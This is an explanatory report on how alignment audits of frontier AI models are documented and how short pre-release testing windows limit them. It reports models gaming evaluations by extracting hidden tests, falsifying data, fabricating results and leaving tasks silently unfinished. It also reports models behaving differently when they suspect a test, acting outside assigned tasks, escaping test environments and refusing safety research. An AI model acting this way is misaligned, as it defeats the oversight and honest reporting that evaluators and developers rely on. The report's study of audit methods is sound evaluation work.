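# What rigorous documentation of AI alignment audits costs when testing time is short

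## What is written down in an alignment audit, and what does that cost?

An alignment audit is a broad examination of whether an AI model behaves as its developer intends, including whether it deceives people, cheats on tasks or exceeds its instructions. Developers audit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and sometimes let outsiders audit them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

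Most alignment audits take place before release, alongside other tests. Many of those tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical weapon. An alignment test measures what the model tends to do when it has the chance. A model that can falsify data may never do it, or may do it once in several hundred attempts, and behavior that rare is hard to find in a few days of testing.

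The developer reports the results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including alignment. The two are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations in it, and third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer) ran others. The best-known third-party evaluators are METR, a research non-profit, Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The list of testers isn't fixed. In September 2026, eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5.

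Brundage and colleagues use "audit" in a stricter sense, to mean a systematic examination of a company's activities, records and claims, with deep access to non-public information. An alignment audit covers only the model. Outsiders do it with whatever access the developer grants them during a testing window, which runs from their first access to the date their findings are due. People who took no part in the audit can judge it only by what the testers wrote down, and writing takes up part of the testing window.

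### One test, from plan to published sentence

Suppose an outside team wants to know whether a new model, working as a research assistant inside an AI company, would secretly sabotage AI safety research. The team and its numbers are imaginary, but the method comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models for such sabotage and found no confirmed cases.

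The team starts with a plan for 400 runs, each a simulated work session. The plan defines sabotage and gives a rule for turning the 400 long conversations into one percentage. The rule matters because a single run can contain several branches. In the set-up that Souly and colleagues used, a second AI model plays the human user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls (its requests to run code or open files). The second model can also rewind the conversation and try another approach, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or remarks that it may be in a test. If that remark appears in three of four branches but not in the last, the run scores 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if any branch counts, and 0.75 if the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues kept the three measures separate. A team that chooses one of them beforehand, and records the choice in a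 file whose date others can verify, can show that it didn't pick the rule to suit the result.

Once access begins, the team records exactly what it is testing. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training, and the one outsiders test may differ from the one released to the public. Settings also affect results. Souly and colleagues found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and in 17.1% with one. Even developers can mix up their models. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publication because it came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

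During a test, the testing software automatically writes a run log containing the settings, every message, every tool call and the scores. The readable record of a single run is called a transcript.

On the second day, the imaginary team finds that the model playing the user keeps making harmless tasks look sinister, which leads to many refusals. Souly and colleagues had a similar problem. Their task about improving a model's mathematics sometimes turned into one about teaching it to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, which the tested models sometimes refused. The imaginary team rewrites its instructions, discards the first 100 runs and continues with 300. It records the change, the date and the reason in a deviation log, along with whether anyone had looked at the discarded results first.

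A third AI model, the grader, goes through the 300 transcripts and flags 14 for sabotage. Two people read the 14 and decide that the grader was wrong about 11 of them. They record which transcripts they read, what they decided and why. Reading the transcripts can completely overturn a finding. In the real test, every flagged run that the researchers checked was a false alarm. Readers also need to know that the researchers checked only a subset of the flagged runs.

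Three runs in 300 remain. The team sends the developer a summary, and the developer prints one sentence in the system card saying that the model sabotaged the research in 1% of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a real example. Apollo Research gave a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts are more useful than percentages alone because they show that one sample was a hundred times the size of the other. They don't show how Apollo defined a false label, whether a person checked the 17 runs, or why the sample sizes differ so much. A full report should include those answers, and a sceptic would also want the files behind it.

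### The eight practices

The imaginary test could leave eight kinds of record:

- a time-stamped plan, with the questions, methods and analysis as they stood before anyone saw results
- a record of the model version and settings, down to the checkpoint, the system prompt and the tools
- an automatic run log
- a deviation log, which lists departures from the plan with dates and reasons
- notes from reading transcripts
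- a summary report, short enough for the developer to print in its system card
- a full public report, with methods, results and limitations
- release of the complete audit trail to an outsider, meaning all the records that let someone else trace a finding back to the tests behind it

An outsider with the audit trail can recount the 14 flagged runs instead of trusting the team's count. Brundage and colleagues ask for a comparable check, in which another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. In their scheme, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report. Other employees and government bodies may get a version with light redaction (the removal of confidential or hazardous material), and the public gets a summary.

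*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations. Its desirable minimum is that evaluators register a plan before testing and later register a final report alongside it, explaining any departures from the plan.

### Why anyone wants the records

Evaluators make many choices that affect a result, some of them after seeing results. METR (2026) faced an extreme case when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. From the same runs, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure (its standard rule), 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them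 as successes. It published all three figures and called none of them robust. METR was testing capability, but the rewound conversations in the sabotage test present the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Developers also gain from flattering results. Carro and colleagues note that a developer can, for example, report only the benchmarks on which its system does well, make comparisons only when they are favourable, or pick the metric that gives the best score. They compare this with medicine, where drug developers with similar incentives often buried evidence of side effects, and where most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a trial's methods and analysis in advance. Outside evaluators have less to gain, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

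Readers who want to allow for such pressures usually lack the information they need. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much they disclosed about each topic, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers evaluated, 0.35 on the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the auditors were selected and who paid them. These reports are old by the field's standards. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a bad test would score well if it was thoroughly documented.

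OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its GPT-6 Astra test substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model's reasoning often referred to being under evaluation and the testing window was short. Even a perfect audit trail would not have fixed either problem, and taking hours from testing to compile it would have made the second slightly worse.

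### Three costs

The staff time spent on documentation is the hours people put into a record beyond what the test would have taken anyway. A run log adds few hours. Reading transcripts is harder to classify. It is arguably part of the test, because a team that skips it may report false alarms as sabotage, and only writing notes would then count as documentation. Computing costs are excluded if the evaluator would have made the same runs without keeping records.

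Release delay is the number of days that writing a record pushes back the release. Writing delays the release only if it is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the release date. If two people finish a report while engineers are still preparing the launch, the report causes no delay.

The burden of confidentiality is the hardest to quantify. A complete record can expose a developer's secrets, such as the raw reasoning of an unreleased model. It can also expose hazardous information. Brundage and colleagues warn that in fields like biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate widely. Reviewing and redacting the text takes staff time and causes delay. Confidentiality can also limit the evaluator's independence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required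 review and approval of the published post. METR states that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Before, inside and after the testing window

An hour of documentation costs the same in wages whenever it is done, but it reduces testing time if it is done while the team has access to the model. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A team of four working eight hours a day would have 96 working hours in that time. If ten of those hours went on paperwork, the team would lose about a tenth of its working time with the model and could not recover it once access ended. Doing the same work a month earlier would take no time from testing.

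Much of the work can be done in advance this way. The definition of sabotage, the counting rule, the outline of the report and most of the software do not depend on the checkpoint. Souly and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by inspecting the real program's requests, and then used it for all four models. In the protocol of Carro and colleagues, three of the six phases (goals, design and project plan) come before any data collection. Some preparation requires early access, though. Souly and colleagues based some of their scenarios on what they had seen an earlier checkpoint of the Opus 4.5 preview do.

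The team can create other records only during the testing window. For example, it can't record a checkpoint's identifier before receiving the checkpoint. A deviation log is much less useful if the team reconstructs it from memory two weeks later, because the log is meant to show which decisions came before the results.

Time for documentation is easier to find after release. UK AISI shared early results from its sabotage tests in November 2025, and the detailed case study followed in April 2026. Developers also use this period to make corrections. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Records published at this stage come too late to inform the release decision, but customers and the people who plan the next audit can still use them.

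## How long do outside testers get before a release?

Since late 2024, outside testers have usually had between three days and three weeks with a new model before its release, judging by the cases where someone disclosed the length. One working day spent on records takes up a third of a three-day window and about a fifteenth of a three-week one.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, is the fullest public list of testing windows. The author had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, do the research, then spot-checked and corrected it, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the original documents. Several of the originals agree with the list. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the same dates for UK AISI and Apollo. METR wrote that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release, and its report on GPT-5 says it first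 had access four weeks before release. For the other rows credited to miclchen below, this report relies on the list's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

Besides METR, Apollo and UK AISI, the table includes SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Window | Calendar or working days | Source |
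|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | calendar | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week for most of the work | unclear | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | calendar | miclchen; METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | unclear | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 22 days to preliminary results, 28 to release | calendar | miclchen; METR |
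| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | under a week | calendar | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 10 days to preliminary results, 15 to release | calendar | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | probably calendar | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | one week | unclear | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 days | working | Anthropic |
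| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo | length not disclosed; first checkpoint 12 days before release | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | calendar | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | length not disclosed | – | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | unclear | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | no access before release | – | eWeek |

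Counting a testing window in calendar days overstates the time testers have to work. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, but only six were weekdays, and one of those was Good Friday. UK AISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days starting on Thursday 13 November 2025. That figure is probably in calendar days and so covers six weekdays, because eight working days would have ended on 24 November, the day Anthropic released the model. METR had GPT-5 for longer, but still only 17 weekdays before preliminary results, fewer than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice calls appropriate for most evaluations.

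METR considered two or three weeks a short time to test o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had tried the model only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected higher scores with more elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools to bring out what a model can do. A hurried test is therefore likely to underestimate a model's capabilities. METR added that capability testing before release was not enough to manage risk by itself.

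### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Its eight sources, whom TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff or third-party testers, said they had recently had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the newspaper found that testers sometimes had less than a week for new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" came from a current tester. The best argument in the story for longer testing is that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's summary.

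OpenAI disputed the description. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it was not "very fair" to say that OpenAI had reduced testing. The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing and managing dangerous capabilities. These responses did not address the claim about days. OpenAI came closer to addressing it that summer, in a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. When asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before the release of o3, the company chose "more than two weeks" from a list of ranges.

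These accounts can all be true if OpenAI gave METR 15 days with o3 and other testers less than a week. The comparison with GPT-4 is less certain. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before it launched the model, but miclchen found no statement of how long they had access. The six months may cover the whole testing programme, including OpenAI's own work, in which case it is a poor comparison for one evaluator's 15 days.

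Not every evaluator had generous access in the early years. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have no special access afterwards. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* fits that account. After GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, the next entry is GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI launched that model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but supporting some evaluations doesn't mean giving any one evaluator regular access.

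Eight anonymous sources say the time allowed for testing fell from months to days for at least some testers of OpenAI's models. Their accounts do not establish that a typical third-party evaluator once had six months.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

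In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it might be in a test, which evaluators call verbalised evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. The system card's summary, which Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, ends with a warning that the testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic described the engagement as inconclusive and said that it remained interested in testing with Apollo.

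Apollo had time to run its existing tests but not to develop new ones that the model would not recognise as tests. It is unclear from the summary whether another week would have been enough, because Apollo did not estimate how long the new experiments would take. With more time, Apollo might have produced a formal assessment, or it might only have had better grounds for deciding not to give one.

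UK AISI did produce findings on the same model, in three working days. It was asking a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and had already run tests of this kind on Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November. It found no sabotage. It also found that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among other caveats, the institute noted that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

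The two evaluators' remarks on evaluation awareness are hard to reconcile. Apollo observed high levels of it, while UK AISI found that the model mentioned being evaluated in just 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for the two older models. Different scenarios could explain the gap, but outsiders cannot check because Apollo's five-sentence summary gives no rate and does not describe the tests. UK AISI's other measurements suggest that the model recognized evaluations more often than it mentioned them. When asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

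Without Apollo's brief summary, a reader who knew that Apollo had tested the model and reported no misalignment might have mistaken that for a clean result. Apollo took a similar view of its GPT-6 Astra results seven months later.

Anthropic's own staff were also short of time with Opus 4.6. They used the model, through Claude Code, to debug its test software, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that teams under time pressure might accept code changes they did not fully understand. A log of changes to the test software is more useful than usual in those conditions, but staff have less time to keep one.

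### What a number of days leaves out

Outside testers usually have to deliver results some days before launch. METR received o1-preview nine days before OpenAI released it and finished testing six days later. It shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. In these three cases, the first deadline fell with between a fifth and a third of the time between first access and launch remaining. METR may have kept testing, but OpenAI had less time to act on later findings before release.

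Outside testers also don't spend all of their access window testing. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Usage caps can limit testing further, because a capped team may not be able to make up for a lost day by running more tests at once. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced caps, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported no limits.

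Outside testers sometimes get an earlier version of the model than the one released. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, and METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final version. METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its report doesn't give the number of days. Developers have to choose between giving testers more time with an early checkpoint and less time with the final model.

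Safeguards can change just as late. Before the release of GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its own testing campaigns confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI could not properly test that final configuration, and its earlier access did not help it verify the fix.

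Even the release date can be ambiguous. On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), general availability was to follow in the following weeks. An evaluator who missed the first date could still have reported before most customers had the model.

Sources also differ on how long testers had. For o3, OpenAI reports 15 days and METR reports three weeks, but they may be counting different things, such as access and total work. For GPT-5, METR first got access four weeks before release, but the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous outside access lasted between two and three weeks. METR's access may not have been continuous, or the shorter figure may count only the time up to the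 preliminary results.

The largest distortion probably comes from the windows missing from the table. Miclchen included only models with a disclosed duration, which leaves out releases that had no outside testing, so a complete table would probably contain more zeros. The only figure for Google DeepMind is "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI answered in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card of its own. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "to our best knowledge" the model had no safety evaluations at all, though a missing system card does not prove that no tests were run.

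### Is the time shrinking?

The disclosed cases are too scattered to show a steady trend. METR's testing time grew from about a week for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about three weeks for GPT-5. It then fell to ten days before preliminary results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though METR may have needed less time for that model because it was a coding variant in the same family. UK AISI's testing time with Anthropic's models looks more like a decline, from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI had less than a week with the earlier Sonnet 4.5, and it did test Mythos 5.

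Testing windows differ between developers at least as noticeably as they have changed over time. Anthropic's windows, where the length was disclosed, all lasted about eight days or less. OpenAI's ranged from three days to three weeks, depending on the evaluator and the model. METR had most of the long windows, so the difference may be due as much to METR's methods as to OpenAI's willingness to give testers more time.

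By autumn 2026, outside testing before release was common among the leading developers but still far from guaranteed. UK AISI and Apollo both tested GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes a UK AISI finding that the model sometimes took actions outside its assigned task even when the limits were explicit. On 22 September, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 made in partnership with Anthropic. METR's public list gives the evaluation's date but not how long METR had access.

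Some outside work is becoming less tied to release dates. METR says two broader risk assessment exercises in 2026 ran from February to March and from August to October, much longer than the windows in the table. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR argues that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised outsiders access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and that many safety researchers think it falls far short of the promise.

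## What mistakes does a fuller record prevent?

Ten hours of paperwork takes up much of a three-day testing window, but it is worth the time if the records stop a developer or regulator from misjudging a model. In a few cases, we can tell what readers would probably have believed without the record. The most useful record was usually short, either a note of the model's version and settings or someone's notes from reading transcripts.

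### False successes and false failures

The clearest recent case is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under METR's standard rule, the estimate was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Someone who saw only this estimate would have thought Sol was capable but unremarkable.

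The alternative estimates show how unreliable that reading was. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate, which counted cheating as success, was well beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

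METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows instead of solving the task as intended. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests used to score its work. An automatic scorer that checks only whether those tests pass could count the result as a success.

Taking notes on the transcripts was the sufficient practice that took the least work, because a team that knows which runs involved cheating can calculate the score with and without them. Registering a plan would not have solved this problem, because a team could have registered METR's usual rule, followed it exactly and published 11 hours without showing readers how much the result depended on the rule. A run log would have contained the evidence, but someone had to look for it.

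METR reports a higher detected cheating rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but gives no figure. It also believes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate, so a fair comparison with a later model would need those details as well as the figure.

The extra figures changed how much anyone should trust the measurement, but perhaps not the overall judgement of risk. METR still believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers also had some warning from the system card, in which OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World.

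METR's 2024 test of o1-preview had the opposite problem, because the score was probably too low. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities. Small changes to the agent scaffold had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. For example, a model might work out the right answer but get no credit because it called a tool in the wrong format.

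Without the information about failures, readers could have taken o1-preview's score as an upper limit on its abilities when it was a lower limit. Notes on the failed transcripts would have prevented that mistake, even if they only gave the number of failures that looked fixable. But METR would have needed more testing time to find out what o1-preview would score after the fixes.

Reading transcripts can also lower a score. OpenAI tested o1 and related models on tasks such as setting up a server to run another AI model. The automatic grader occasionally recorded a pass, but OpenAI inspected every passing run and found that the models had silently left major parts of each task unfinished, in several cases by substituting an easier model for the one specified. OpenAI did not count those passes. The check was probably quick because passes were rare, whereas reading every failure would have taken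 much longer. A team with only a few hours for reading can start with whichever outcome is less common.

### Version and settings

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10%. Anyone comparing the two numbers would think OpenAI had exaggerated by a factor of two and a half.

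The tests differed slightly in what they measured. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested a pre-release version, said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, quotes three further possibilities from Epoch: OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more computation per question, or run a different set of problems (the older set had 180 and Epoch's had 290).

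OpenAI had disclosed some of this. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 scored more than 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025), and the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. But the higher figure drew the attention, and readers had no complete list of the settings behind it.

o3's score of 10% on Epoch's 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. If the set contained all 180 of the older problems, o3 solved at most about 29 of those, or 16%. The change of problems would then not explain the whole gap, and the model, scaffold or computation probably mattered as well. Outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. Epoch had the same difficulty with o3-mini. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment on OpenAI's higher score for that model, "We lack full insight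 into their methods".

Recording the model version and settings in a few lines beside each score would have been the easiest way to prevent the false comparison. Measuring each setting's effect would have required new runs that changed one setting at a time.

Epoch AI now recommends its log viewer as the best way to understand the settings it uses on FrontierMath. The viewer covers only the 12 public problems out of 338, because publishing the rest would spoil the benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so readers who know this but don't know the settings have more reason to suspect an unfair advantage.

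Missing settings are common in academic work too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched the OpenAlex database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal one, and reported a numerical result. An AI model extracted information from the abstracts and from the 4,766 full texts it could read. To check the extraction, two people independently coded a sample.

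Each percentage below covers only the papers where the detail applied and the extraction worked.

| Detail | Full-text papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of testing | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.18% |

Missing test dates made the study's results less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on this index. When a paper gave no date, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 10.45 points on that assumption, but 14.84 if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. For the 746 usable papers that stated a date, it was 3.52. Those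 papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but leaving out one line about the test date clearly allows for a large error.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that most papers could disclose the essentials in about 500 characters, or roughly two sentences. Those sentences would give the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to assess, and whether reasoning was on. Of the eight practices, recording the version and settings would cover nearly all of this. An evaluator could write most of it on the first morning of a testing window.

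The study does not show that the omissions led to wrong conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments, and they say they cannot tell whether a newer model or different settings would have changed a particular result. They sampled academic papers about applied tasks, so the percentages are not estimates for alignment audits by METR or UK AISI.

Their own documentation better shows what a longer report can do. One of their measures compares each tested model with a stronger relative released within 90 days. For 2,588 of the 4,014 papers in that comparison, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the limit. Using OpenAI's date reduces the median gap from 12.63 points to 8.54.

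Gringras and Salahshoor had registered the 90-day limit in advance, so readers have less reason to suspect that they chose it to get the result. The full report shows how much depends on one day. It also includes a registered prediction that failed, which was that papers with negative conclusions about AI would test significantly weaker models than papers with positive ones. In a list of deviations, the team explains that it replaced its planned extraction model with one that cost about 7% as much. One sentence in a summary would have been enough for the GPT-4 date, but someone had to do the sensitivity analysis first.

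### Whether developers act on findings

Better records do not guarantee that anyone will fix a problem. In November 2026, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School, published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which examined how companies and policymakers responded to outside tests. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models.

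The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning the test results pointed to a possible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

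The 86% shows how rarely outsiders can confirm that a significant finding led to a proportionate change, not how often developers ignored a risk. To count as having responded, a company had to document a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and publicly attribute it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would therefore look the same as one that did nothing.

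None of the eight practices fills this gap by itself, because they document the test, not the developer's response. The summary report comes closest. A developer that prints an evaluator's findings in its system card could add a sentence to each one saying what it changed in response. Writing the sentence would take minutes, though making the change might take much longer. The Belfer Center suggests going further and adopting formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, as industries such as food, drugs and finance do.

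The figures also don't show whether better-documented findings get better responses. A developer may be more likely to act on a finding it can reproduce from a run log, but a count of responses across 449 reports of varying quality doesn't establish that.

### The case for longer reports

The evidence for full reports and complete audit trails is weaker than the evidence for short notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a detailed report lets readers examine the reasoning, find gaps and distinguish well-supported conclusions from tentative ones. Staufer and colleagues argue that even a rigorous evaluation can offer little insight if its results are reported selectively or unclearly. Both arguments are plausible, but neither estimates how many mistakes longer reports would prevent. For example, a full report from Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 might or might not explain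 why Apollo saw more signs of evaluation awareness than UK AISI did.

Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* makes a stronger case for giving outsiders the underlying records. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had gone beyond their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. An audit trail would help outsiders verify such an account and perhaps reproduce the events. It may not help them discover an incident, because they would need to know which records to request.

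### Good records of weak tests

A complete record can describe a test that could not have answered the question. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) analyse models that behave differently because their surroundings resemble a test. In their example, an evaluator finds that a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is at most 10%. If test-like conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in ordinary use is 25%. More test runs would make the 5% estimate more precise, but the developer's claim would still be false.

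Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score cannot reveal such a difference. Suppose one model always behaves well in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. Over an equal mix of settings, both score 50%. A run log that recorded each run's setting would distinguish the two models. But if the evaluator used only test-like settings, even a perfect log would not show how either model behaves in ordinary ones.

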